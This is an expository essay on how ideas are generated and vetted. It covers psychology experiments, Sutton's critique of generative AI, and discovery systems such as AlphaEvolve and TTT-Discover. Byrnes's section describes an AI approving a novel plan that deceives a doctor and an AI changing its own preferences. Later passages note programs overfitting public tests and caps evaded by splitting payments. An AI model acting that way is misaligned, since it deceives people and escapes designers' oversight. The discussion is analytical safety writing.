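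The psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other.

| Idea | p | u | v | Sightedness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one cord and reach for the other | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull one cord over with a pole | 0.50 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.855 |

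Reaching for the cord is a completely blind idea, and it is useless. Swinging the cord works, though that idea is almost as blind. Because blind ideas can be useful or useless, Simonton concludes that the thinker has to test them.

The formulas are less helpful as evidence that creativity needs blindness. A low p and a low v raise creativity and lower sightedness by definition, so no experiment could have shown otherwise. The sightedness measure can also mislead. Suppose a carpenter knows 20 sound ways to join two boards and is equally likely to think of any of them. Each has a p of 0.05, a u of 1 and a v of 1, which gives a sightedness of 0.05. Each idea therefore counts as 95 per cent blind, although she knew beforehand that it would work.

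Simonton's verbal account is more useful. He calls a search blind to the extent that an idea's chance of turning up is "decoupled" from its usefulness. By that standard, a radar's search is blind, a chess master's is not, and a language model's becomes less blind as reinforcement learning makes successful answers more likely.

### Sutton's missing step

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, applied the theory to current AI in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a 2026 talk. He divides discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention, and finds these steps in evolution, science, planning and reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his view that a purely generative model lacks the evaluation step when it runs. The model has learned to produce text or pictures like its examples,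 and its outputs vary partly by chance. He argues that good outputs usually owe their quality to the examples, and that the model cannot tell whether a new output that goes beyond them is an improvement. Sutton says such novelty "flickers into existence" and is lost if nothing recognises its value.

Generating many ideas is little help without a way to select the good ones. Suppose one output in a thousand is a good new idea. If a model produces a thousand outputs, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is good. Someone who picks an output at random still has only a one in a thousand chance of getting a good idea. A reliable checker would raise that chance to 63 per cent, because it would find a good idea whenever there was one.

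Deutsch's complaint against optimisers was that a rule for choosing among guesses cannot supply new ones. Sutton makes the reverse complaint, arguing that a machine that supplies guesses has no way to identify which to keep. The two claims are compatible because they concern systems that lack different parts.

Sutton credits several AI systems with true discovery, including AlphaGo, AlphaProof (which writes mathematical proofs) and Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool). The results of these three can be checked, since a Go game has a winner, a computer can verify a formal proof, and code passes or fails its tests. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is also on his list but fits less easily, because it learned mainly from shapes that biologists had already worked out. That is closer to the kind of training Sutton criticises.

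Claude Code is a language model with tools around it, so its place on the list rules out any claim that language models cannot take part in discovery. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) concludes that Sutton's argument holds for a generator on its own but not for a system that contains one. The Decoder describes the argument as aimed at models that do not evaluate their output as they run, so the two sides have little to disagree about.

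Another reply is that developers now train language models by reinforcement as well as imitation, so the models' answers already reflect a great deal of evaluation, even though nothing computes a reward when somebody uses the model. The Context dismisses this, arguing that such training only sharpens what the base model could already do. It also claims that nothing supports the idea that a model can find entirely new solutions on its own. The shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues found in their artificial grammar count against such a broad claim. Many models also learn to check their work while writing an answer. This checking may be poor, but it is still evaluation at run time, inside the generator. Sutton's argument therefore supports separate roles for generating and evaluating more clearly than it supports separate components.

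Sutton is also dissatisfied with the supply of variation. A neural network gets most of its variety at the start, from its random initial settings. As training continues, it can become rigid and lose its ability to learn. He wants systems that keep renewing part of their structure, retaining what works and discarding the rest.

### Why psychologists neglected the question

Psychologists were slow to study how people come up with options. Smaldino and Richerson attribute this to the habit, borrowed from economics, of imagining a lone decision-maker with a complete list of choices. The habit lasted because it produced coherent theories and helped researchers learn a lot about how people choose. Kalis and colleagues add that narrowing the options gives experimenters more control, so even the few studies of option generation mostly dealt with tightly constrained situations, such as choosing a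 chess move or throwing a basketball.

Theories of search specify only when somebody should stop looking and settle for the best option so far. A mouse that keeps looking for a nest site still needs some way to find candidate sites, and Smaldino and Richerson point out that these theories take that for granted.

Smaldino and Richerson think that an agent's goals partly determine its options. Punching the waiter isn't an option for most people who walk into a restaurant, but it becomes one for a jealous man whose girlfriend the waiter has stolen. Two agents with the same goal can still have different options. Rats, which are partly aquatic, readily learn to find a platform hidden under water, while short-tailed opossums generally do not, although they should be physically capable of it. Smaldino and Richerson attribute this difference to what each species has evolved to notice.

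People also get many of their options from one another. Advice is often most useful when it suggests something the listener had not considered. It can come from someone who does not serve the listener's objective and who may have learned of the option while pursuing a different one.

However, a list of influences does not explain how people generate options. Kolodny (2013), in *Option generation in decision-making research*, similarly complained that Kalis and colleagues had explained what option generation is but not how it happens. He asked for models precise enough to run on a computer.

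### What comes to mind for dinner

Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose, in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, that people store a rough average of how good each option has been in the past. This average brings a few candidates to mind with little effort. People then work out how good each candidate would be on this occasion and choose accordingly. For example, someone cooking for a guest may think of steak because it has usually been good, then reject it because the guest is a vegetarian.

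Morris and colleagues simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Working out an action's present value takes 1 unit, carrying out an action takes 25, and looking up a stored average takes none. An agent that evaluates every action has time to carry out only one, while an agent that always acts on habit, using only stored averages, can carry out 41. The table gives approximate results calculated from these assumptions, with a correlation of 0.5 between stored and present values. Values are in standard deviations above the average action.

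| How the agent finds its candidates | Average value of an action | Number of actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best by stored average | 1.62 | 41 | 66 |
| Evaluates the top five by stored average | 2.44 | 34 | 83 |
| Evaluates five at random | 1.16 | 34 | 39 |
| Evaluates all 1,000 | 3.24 | 1 | 3 |

In the simulations, the best number of candidates to evaluate ranged from 2 to 12, except when the correlation was perfect, where pure habit did best. Candidates picked by stored average did much better than random ones, so an agent like this is worse off with a generator that ignores the objective.

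The researchers then ran nine experiments with 3,972 participants to test whether people work this way. In the first, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. Afterwards they listed every dish that had come to mind and rated how much they generally liked each one and how well it suited the occasion.

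| Share of dishes rated above the midpoint | General liking | Suitability that night |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes that came to mind | 66% | 49% |
| Dishes that people chose | Much the same | 85% |

How much people generally liked a dish had about three times as much influence on whether it came to mind as how suitable it was (0.47 against 0.16 on a common scale). Suitability then dominated their choice. In a second experiment, people chose a dinner for a friend and would not eat any of it themselves, but their own tastes still strongly influenced which dishes they thought of.

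The food experiments have two weaknesses. People may misremember what they considered, and researchers cannot observe the dishes that never came to mind, so they had to infer how likely each dish was to come to mind. An experiment with the months of the year removed the second problem, because researchers know all twelve options. Each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, and people learned these values by making 132 choices between pairs of months. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet (the best answer is May). The experimenters made it clear that the points no longer mattered.

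Months that had been worth more points still came to mind more often. Among the first 324 people, the estimated effect implies that the odds of coming to mind were about 42 per cent higher for a month that had been worth 12 points than for one worth 1. In a replication with 373 people, the odds were about 26 per cent higher, and the result was only just significant. After a month came to mind, its old value had no detectable effect on the choice.

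The worst months also came to mind slightly more often than middling ones, so part of the effect may be that extremes are memorable. Morris and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment in which half the participants lost points instead of gaining them. Overall, high-value items came to mind more often, but there was no reliable effect among those who lost points. Stored value may affect what comes to mind only when it is based on gains, or two opposing tendencies may have cancelled out.

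Another experiment asked some people which meal they would most want for dinner and others which they would least want. Dishes people liked came to mind during the search for the worst meal over six times as often as dishes they disliked came to mind during the search for the best. This might be partly because there are more pleasant dishes than unpleasant ones. A version with months, where the numbers were balanced, had a similar result, but the researchers consider it preliminary.

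If Morris and colleagues are right, people generate and choose options by distinct processes that use different information. But the generating process is not independent of reward, because past reward trained it. The separation becomes visible when circumstances change. The person planning a soft, dry dinner chooses by a new standard, but the foods that come to mind are still those that have usually tasted good. In ordinary life the two standards mostly agree, and generating options this way saves her a lot of thinking.

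The experiments also do not establish that generating and selecting occur in separate parts of the brain. Morris and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which patients with damage to a region important for storing values had trouble generating options. This supports the view that generation depends on value, but it does not show that the two processes occur in different places.

Memory also affects which options people think of. Someone who needs a soft dinner can search memory directly for soft foods and think of soup, which may be why suitability had some effect on what came to mind. *Retrieval-constrained valuation*, a study of choices among several kinds of consumer goods, found that a model combining memory and value predicted people's choices better than a model of either alone.

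### First thoughts and later ones

Questions about dinner or the months of the year have fairly obvious lists of possible answers. In *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*, Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022) ran three experiments on everyday problems with no such list. They used language models to measure how similar in meaning people's successive options were. The first options tended to be good and similar to one another, while later ones were increasingly dissimilar and less valuable.

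A generator that starts with whatever has usually worked would be expected to produce this pattern. It is efficient when the answer is close to familiar ones, but otherwise a person has to get through a run of worse ideas to reach the answer and may reasonably give up first. The pattern therefore gives some support to the view that good new ideas need a source that relies less on past success, although a decline in average value does not show how often a late idea is the best.

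People may also start evaluating options before they finish generating them. *Evidence for Dynamic Consideration Set Construction in Open-Ended Problems* reports two experiments that support a model in which people repeatedly decide whether to look for more options based on how good the options so far have been. Morris and colleagues likewise separate the two stages only for convenience. Poor candidates can lead a person to generate more, just as a lack of food makes the bacterium tumble again.

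### Thoughts and their assessors

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses a similar division to think about AI that might one day learn as the brain does. In his model of the brain, a thought generator proposes a thought, which may be a plan, a memory or an idea about calculus, and a set of thought assessors evaluates it. One assessor estimates how good or bad the thought is, and others predict whether it calls for a bodily reaction, such as releasing the stress hormone cortisol. If the thought scores well, it persists and may lead to action; otherwise another replaces it. The assessors learn from signals that more primitive parts of the brain produce by instinct.

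Byrnes is concerned about what happens when the generator comes up with something new, such as a stethoscope with a laser built into it or a plan to overthrow the government with mind-control beams. Since anyone can think these thoughts, they must consist of familiar pieces. The assessor has no experience of the whole, so it values it more or less by the values of its pieces. Suppose, to simplify, that it adds them up, and that it has learned to give +6 to curing a disease and −4 to deceiving a doctor. A plan to cure a disease by deceiving a doctor scores +2 and goes ahead, even if the designer would not have approved.

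Byrnes infers that an AI may not respond to its own new ideas as its designers would have wanted, even if it judged all the old ones well. An alarm that flags thoughts unlike any the assessors were trained on could help, but it would also flag many of the inventions people wanted from the system.

The generator can also produce thoughts about the agent's own preferences. Byrnes imagines a parent who suspects that reading nihilist philosophy would make him stop caring about his children. Because he cares about them now, the thought of reading it is unattractive, so he doesn't. Byrnes thinks that an AI of this kind could also find ways to make itself like or dislike something. Its designers would then have to consider how its assessors' ratings might change, as well as what they are at the start.

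## Systems that pair a proposer with an evaluator

In several AI systems, a language model proposes new candidates and an ordinary program runs and scores each one. Because these are separate components, researchers can weaken or replace one of them and measure the difference, which is hard to do with human thinking.

Google DeepMind published an early system of this kind, FunSearch, in 2023. One of its tasks was to find large cap sets. The card game Set contains a small version of the problem. Each of its 81 cards has four features, each with three possible values, and players look for three cards that are either all alike or all different in each feature. A cap set is a collection of cards with no such trio, and the largest possible one in the game has 20 cards. A version with eight features would have 3^8 = 6,561 cards. The largest previously known cap set for that version had 496 cards,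 and FunSearch found one with 512.

The language model wrote short functions that gave every card a priority, rather than listing the 512 cards itself. A fixed program then added cards in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a trio. The function's score was the size of the resulting collection.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor. The new system can change hundreds of lines of code, while FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, compared with the millions FunSearch needed from small language models. It also does better with better models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

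The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluation function that turns any version of the program into one or more scores. The program can be very crude at first. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle, which the paper illustrates with a program that learns to classify images:

1. The database picks a program to improve and some others as inspiration. In the example, the current program classifies 86.2 per cent of images correctly and an earlier one 79.6 per cent.
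2. AlphaEvolve builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material from the user, and asks for a new idea.
3. The language model replies with pieces of the old code and their replacements. Here it doubles the number of blocks in the image classifier from three to six and changes the training method.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the changes and runs the evaluation function on the new program. It can start with easy tests and drop a program that fails them, to save time on the harder ones.
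5. Promising programs go into the database with their scores, where they can serve as material for later prompts.

These steps closely match Sutton's variation, evaluation and selective retention. The language model does not learn during the search, and the objective affects its proposals only through the prompt, which contains high-scoring programs and their scores. Its proposals depend on both what has scored well so far and the general knowledge of code it gained in earlier training.

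The database keeps some programs besides the best ones. Its design draws on methods that preserve several kinds of good solution and let partly isolated populations develop side by side. Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the one they cared about. They suggest that programs that are good in different ways give the language model more varied examples. If so, candidates that serve another goal can help with the main one, although the evidence is a general observation from their work, not a controlled test.

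Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of 67 problems, reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. A short scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found also recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise stand idle.

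### Which part carries the gain

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and gave each reduced version the same computing budget. In the version without evolution, the language model received the same starting program every time instead of the best results so far. Other versions left out the background on the problem, used only a single small language model, let the system change only one function, or stopped the model from rewriting its own instructions. On matrix multiplication, every reduced version did worse than the full system. On the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, the researchers tested only evolution and background, and both helped.

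The version without evolution is close to plain repeated sampling, so this is evidence that building on earlier successes helps with hard problems. But it comes from the developers' own tests on two problems, with three runs of each version.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, reported a less favourable result. They could not rerun AlphaEvolve because Google has not released its code, so they used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind. They compared it with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, spending $20 per problem on each method. Repeated sampling generates many independent programs with a language model and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, then prompts the model with a random selection of those that ran without errors to generate another batch. It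 uses the programs' scores only to pick the best one at the end.

The table shows five of the nine problems. It includes AlphaEvolve's published results only for reference, since AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
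| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

All three methods got the same result on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, repeated sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and sequential sampling beat it on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. These results give no sign that elaborate evolution is worth the added complexity at $20 a problem, but they do not rule out an advantage at larger budgets. On the kissing number, all three methods fell far short of the 592 spheres that mathematicians had achieved before AlphaEvolve found 593. This was also one of the problems on which AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution, so evolution may matter most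 when a good solution takes many improvements to reach.

How people set up the problem made a bigger difference. AlphaEvolve had improved the bound in the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in the comparison reached the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, a gain more than ten times as large as AlphaEvolve's. The larger option set helped, as it did with the hut that was out of range on the grid. Advice in the prompt also mattered. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve found the best known bound in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three with minimal hints.

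*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. Some of the credit for AlphaEvolve's results therefore belongs to the people who decided what counted as a candidate and how to score it.

The choice of language model seems to matter less if a weak model gets more attempts. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open-source system, which beat AlphaEvolve's published result on a circle-packing problem with each of three commercial language models. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, did not beat that result in the standard number of rounds but did after 50 more.

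*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes during a search, using 121 runs of four such systems on 16 tasks, with 100 rounds per run. The language models' most common edits tuned numerical settings, but edits that changed a program's overall design or made it faster were more likely to raise its score. About 30 per cent of the lines of code the models added exactly matched lines that an earlier edit had deleted. On the mathematical tasks, the winning program was typically only six edits away from the starting program, so most of the effort went into branches that did not lead to the winner.

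A proposer like this generates many bad candidates, which is practical because the evaluator is a program that can discard them quickly and reliably. None of these experiments removed the evaluator, and even plain repeated sampling needs one to pick a winner. The evidence is therefore strongest for the value of a good evaluator and a well-chosen search space, and less certain for the value of evolution. The evaluator's score can also be misleading, since some programs in Pelleriti's runs did well on the public tests but worse on hidden ones.

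### Two ways to multiply 4×4 matrices

Google DeepMind has applied two very different designs to the problem of multiplying matrices with as few multiplications as possible. A matrix is a grid of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method multiplies sums and differences of entries, then combines the products so that the unwanted parts cancel. For example, the top right entry of the answer should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen gets it by adding two of his seven products:

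a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

This looks like no saving at all, but each of the two products also helps to produce another entry of the answer.

The entries can themselves be matrices, so the same method works at every scale. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 by the schoolbook method. Removing one more multiplication saves proportionally more as the matrices grow. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can be split into a 4×4 grid of blocks six times over, and using 48 multiplications each time instead of 49 cuts the total by about 12 per cent. People already knew methods with fewer than 49, but these cannot be applied repeatedly because they do not work when the entries are matrices.

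AlphaTensor (2022) turned the problem into a game for a reinforcement learner. Each move adds one product to the method. The player sets 16 coefficients for each of three choices: which entries of the first matrix to combine, which entries of the second, and where the result goes in the answer. In arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, each of the 48 coefficients has two possible values, so there are 2^48 possible moves, about 280 trillion. In ordinary arithmetic the designers allowed the whole numbers from −2 to 2, which gives 5^48, or about 3.6 × 10^33. The player loses a point for every move, and the game ends when the products add up to the right answer. As in AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggested moves and a tree search looked ahead.

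AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2. The method works only there, because it relies on terms that cancel modulo 2 but not in ordinary arithmetic.

AlphaEvolve's candidates were programs that search for a method, so it did not choose the products one by one. The starting program used a standard technique that adjusts all the coefficients a little at a time to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve's language models proposed changes to that program. The evaluator ran each new version from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers so that the method would be exact. In one sequence of 15 changes, the language models added random noise to help the search explore, a penalty for coefficients far from whole or half numbers, and several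 new settings to tune.

This produced a method with 48 multiplications that works for real and complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues called it the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) repeats the claim. But Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, point out that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in November 2024. Kaporin's method is evidently different. Dumas and colleagues cite later work which holds that no change of coordinates can turn it into AlphaEvolve's, and that it can't be rewritten without complex numbers.

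Dumas and colleagues found a change of coordinates that lets AlphaEvolve's method use ordinary fractions instead of complex numbers, still with 48 multiplications. Their version works in any number system that allows division by 2, which excludes arithmetic modulo 2. It also needs 315 additions and other simple operations, which *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces to 204.

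| Method | Multiplications | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | Any number system |
| Strassen, applied twice (1969) | 49 | Any number system |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 |
| Kaporin (2024) | 48 | Complex numbers |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Real and complex numbers |
| Dumas and colleagues (2025) | 48 | Any system that allows division by 2 |

The comparison shows that the option set limits what a system can find. AlphaTensor's moves did not include complex coefficients, so no amount of searching could have produced AlphaEvolve's method in that form. The program that people gave AlphaEvolve already used complex numbers, so the language model did not introduce them. The table does not show which design is better, because the two systems worked in different number systems, with different amounts of computing, three years apart.

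The designs also separate generating and vetting to different degrees. In AlphaTensor, the network that suggested moves was trained only to win the game. AlphaEvolve's language models learned from human text and code, then received only hints about the objective. Each design found a method that improved on Strassen's for some number system, so a proposer can make a mathematical discovery whether it was trained only on the objective or mostly on other things.

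### Novel approaches that win few medals

Mathematical constructions suit this kind of search because a computer can often score them in seconds. Training a machine-learning program can take hours, so an agent gets far fewer attempts. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied agents on ten competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. Each agent had eight hours and at most ten attempts, and an attempt ended when a program ran successfully and received a score. One group of agents used OpenAI's GPT-5, and the others used Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model.

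Bhushan and colleagues used Boden's distinction between what is new to the thinker and what is new to everyone. They measured the second kind of novelty only within Kaggle, by comparing the agent's solution with between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions to the same competition. A program turned descriptions of all the solutions into lists of numbers and used these to find the human solutions most similar to the agent's. GPT-5 then compared the agent's solution with those human solutions and rated its novelty from 0 to 4.

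| Solutions | Average novelty | Runs that reached medal level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in an agent called AIDE | 1.42 | 21.25% |
| Qwen3-32B, in AIDE | 0.84 | 10.85% |
| Human gold medallists | 0.74 | – |
| Human silver medallists | 0.52 | – |
| Human bronze medallists | 0.29 | – |

GPT-5's solutions were nearly twice as novel as the gold medallists', but only about one run in five was good enough for any medal. People with more novel solutions tended to win better medals, whereas for agents, changes in how new an attempt was to the agent itself barely correlated with changes in score.

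The comparison with people may exaggerate the agents' novelty. The medallists' solutions date from after the competitions ended, when the medallists could study what had worked for everyone else, so they had good reason to stay close to known approaches. A high novelty rating also does not mean an idea is good. As a check, the researchers rated solutions to different competitions as if they were attempts at the one in question, and these scored 2.39, higher than any of the agents.

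Bhushan and colleagues examined what agents did after 92 attempts that ranked among both the most novel 20 per cent and the lowest-scoring 20 per cent. After 87.0 per cent of these attempts, the agent kept refining the same approach, which typically left the score unchanged. Because the researchers deliberately selected novel failures, the figure does not describe how agents treat novel ideas in general, but it does suggest that they are slow to give up on bad ones.

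In one run, for example, GPT-5 was trying to identify diseases in photographs of cassava leaves, and by its fourth attempt it had found an approach unlike any in the human collection. It refined this approach for the rest of the run and got the same accuracy six times in a row. Bhushan and colleagues say that the agent had no signal that its approach had reached its limit and no mechanism for returning to exploration. AIDE always builds on its highest-scoring program, so it is unlikely to develop a new approach that scores poorly at first.

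Changing the search rule did not solve the problem, however. In a smaller test on three competitions, the researchers ran Qwen3-32B in a second agent framework with three search rules, including an evolutionary one. Within a few attempts, all three reached similar levels of novelty and performance. The researchers suspect that other parts of the agent matter more, such as how it modifies programs and what information it keeps between attempts.

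These agents have a proposer and an evaluator, and the proposer produces unusual ideas, yet they rarely win, so having both components is evidently not enough. The score measures how good an attempt is, but an agent deciding whether to persist with an approach needs to know how good that approach could become, and it has little chance to find out in ten attempts. Newer models may judge this better than GPT-5 did.

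### Training the proposer during the search

AlphaEvolve's language model starts each round with the same abilities, however many attempts it has made. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, compare it to a student who can never learn from an assignment. Their system, TTT-Discover, trains its language model on the model's own attempts while it works on a single problem. In each of 50 rounds, the model, the open gpt-oss-120b, makes 512 attempts, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it using their scores. The 25,600 attempts cost about $500.

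Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a high average reward, which is the wrong aim for discovery. A researcher who wants to break a record needs one excellent solution and does not care how bad the others are. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

J = log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward, E is the average over the model's attempts and β sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. Suppose a cautious policy always earns 0.5, while a risky one earns 1 in one attempt out of a hundred and 0 in the rest. The average reward is 0.5 for the cautious policy and 0.01 for the risky one. With β = 10, however, J is 5.0 for the cautious policy and about 5.4 for the risky one, so training favours the risk. If β is too large early on, training becomes unstable, and if it is too small later, the model stops learning from small improvements, so the program adjusts it as it goes.

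TTT-Discover also chooses which earlier solution each attempt starts from. Its rule resembles AlphaGo's and gives a bonus to solutions it has rarely tried to improve. Unlike AlphaGo's, it judges a starting point by the best result reached from it, not the average.

| Problem | Better if | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
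| Running time of a program on an A100 chip, in microseconds | Lower | 4,531 | – | 2,198 |
| Programming contest score | Higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data | Higher | 0.64 | – | 0.71 |

The gains vary widely. The program for the A100 chip ran more than twice as fast as the best human entry, while the contest score was only about 0.01 per cent higher than the best human score. AlphaEvolve produced the earlier AI result on the minimum overlap problem.

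The table cannot show how much of this came from training the proposer, because the earlier systems used other models and budgets. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that TTT-Discover did significantly better than ThetaEvolve with the same model and amount of computing. Both systems train their language model during the search, so this result supports the choice of training objective and starting points more than training itself. They also ran an open-source version of AlphaEvolve with 25,600 attempts, but this is a weak comparison because, as they warn, its prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of space before finishing its answer.

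As in RLVR, the system still has two components, but the scores now change the proposer as well as its prompts, so the proposer becomes less independent of the objective with every round. Zhou and Li found that this kind of training can make a model stop trying solutions it is still able to complete. Yuksekgonul and colleagues share this concern, which is one reason they reward the best attempts and keep returning to neglected solutions. Once the search is over, it hardly matters if the model has stopped trying some solutions, because they only need the one it found.

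*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) splits the proposer into two models. In its system, Guidance-TTT, a small model suggests high-level changes and a much larger one writes the complete solution. When the task is to pack irregular shapes, the small model might suggest a different packing strategy, and the larger one would write the full program to carry it out. Only the small model learns during the search. This avoids the compute needed to train the larger one, and the objective therefore changes the choice of strategy but not the ability to write code.

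### Checking results from outside

Anyone can check the matrix methods by multiplying out the 48 products, and Dumas and colleagues supply a command that does so. The bound on the minimum overlap problem can be checked in a similar way. The system produces a specific function, and a short calculation shows whether it gives the claimed bound, regardless of how the function was found.

A written proof takes more work to verify, unless it is in a formal language that a computer can check. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had made substantial progress on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Bhushan and colleagues consider it unclear whether such successes are isolated or signs of a reliable ability. A correct proof would not show whether the model had a separate checker, generated thousands of failed attempts or found the argument in one go,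 so such results can count for or against a separate evaluator only if the developer also discloses how the system generated and checked its candidates.

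## How vetting works and where it fails

A matrix method is easy to vet because anyone can multiply it out. No calculation can settle how good a business strategy or a medical treatment is, so the evaluator has to estimate it. New options are the hardest to estimate because they have no track record.

### What different evaluators can judge

An exact checker applies a rule that leaves no room for opinion. A program that checks formal proofs confirms that each line follows from earlier ones, and it handles a bizarre proof as easily as a familiar one. But it confirms only that the proof establishes the statement somebody typed in, which may not be what they meant. Software tests are less conclusive because they cover only some possible inputs. If a program gives the wrong answer to one input in 1,000, it has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 100 random tests. AlphaEvolve's automatic tests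 are most trustworthy where the score directly measures what people want, such as a correct method with fewer multiplications.

Where no exact rule exists, developers often train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which outputs people would prefer. They show people pairs of outputs and record which one each person picks. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers output i to output j with probability

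1 / (1 + e^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/β))

where R is how good an output is and β is how noisy the person's judgement is. If β is 1, an output that is better by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that is better by 3 wins 95 per cent of the time. The network learns scores that fit the recorded choices. It will give a score to anything, but for an output unlike those in the comparisons, the score is an extrapolation. Like Byrnes's assessors, it may value a new whole by its familiar parts.

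Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody thought to write down, ask questions, and refuse to approve a plan they do not understand. But they are slow, and a plan can look good to them without being good.

Some rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on using the internet, reject a candidate whatever its score. A rule about something easy to measure works as well on new options as on old ones. A ban on payments above £100 stops a payment of £5,000 whatever the money is for, but it does not stop 50 payments of £100 if nobody thought to limit the total. A list of approved plans is harder to get round, but it rules out any new plan. A rule against "causing harm", by contrast, needs a person or a learned scorer to judge the consequences.

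### When most of what passes is bad

Even an accurate evaluator will pass mostly bad options if good ones are rare enough. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is good, and that the evaluator passes 95 per cent of good candidates and 1 per cent of bad ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, 100 are good, and 95 of those pass. Of the 99,900 bad ones, 999 pass. The share of good candidates among those that pass is

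95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7 per cent

The evaluator still saves most of the reviewing time. If a person needs ten minutes to examine each candidate, the 1,094 that passed would take her 182 hours, while the original 100,000 would have taken nearly 16,700. But a system that acted on every candidate that passed would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

The table shows what happens to the 100,000 candidates if one thing changes.

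| Change | Good ones that pass | Bad ones that pass | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Evaluator passes every good candidate | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| Evaluator passes 0.1% of bad candidates | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Generator makes one good candidate in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| A second, independent check has the same error rates | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Recognising every good candidate barely helps, because the main problem is the bad candidates that the evaluator accepts. Making the generator ten times better helps as much as making the evaluator ten times stricter, so a generator that tends to produce good candidates can make up for a weak evaluator.

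A second check seems to give the most improvement for the effort, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons will probably overrate many of the same candidates, and if they always agree, the second adds nothing. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator is equally reliable on every candidate, but a learned evaluator is probably less reliable on unusual ones.

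### Why the top score is too high

Many systems use best-of-n sampling instead of a pass mark. They generate n candidates, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. This selection introduces a bias even when the evaluator is unbiased.

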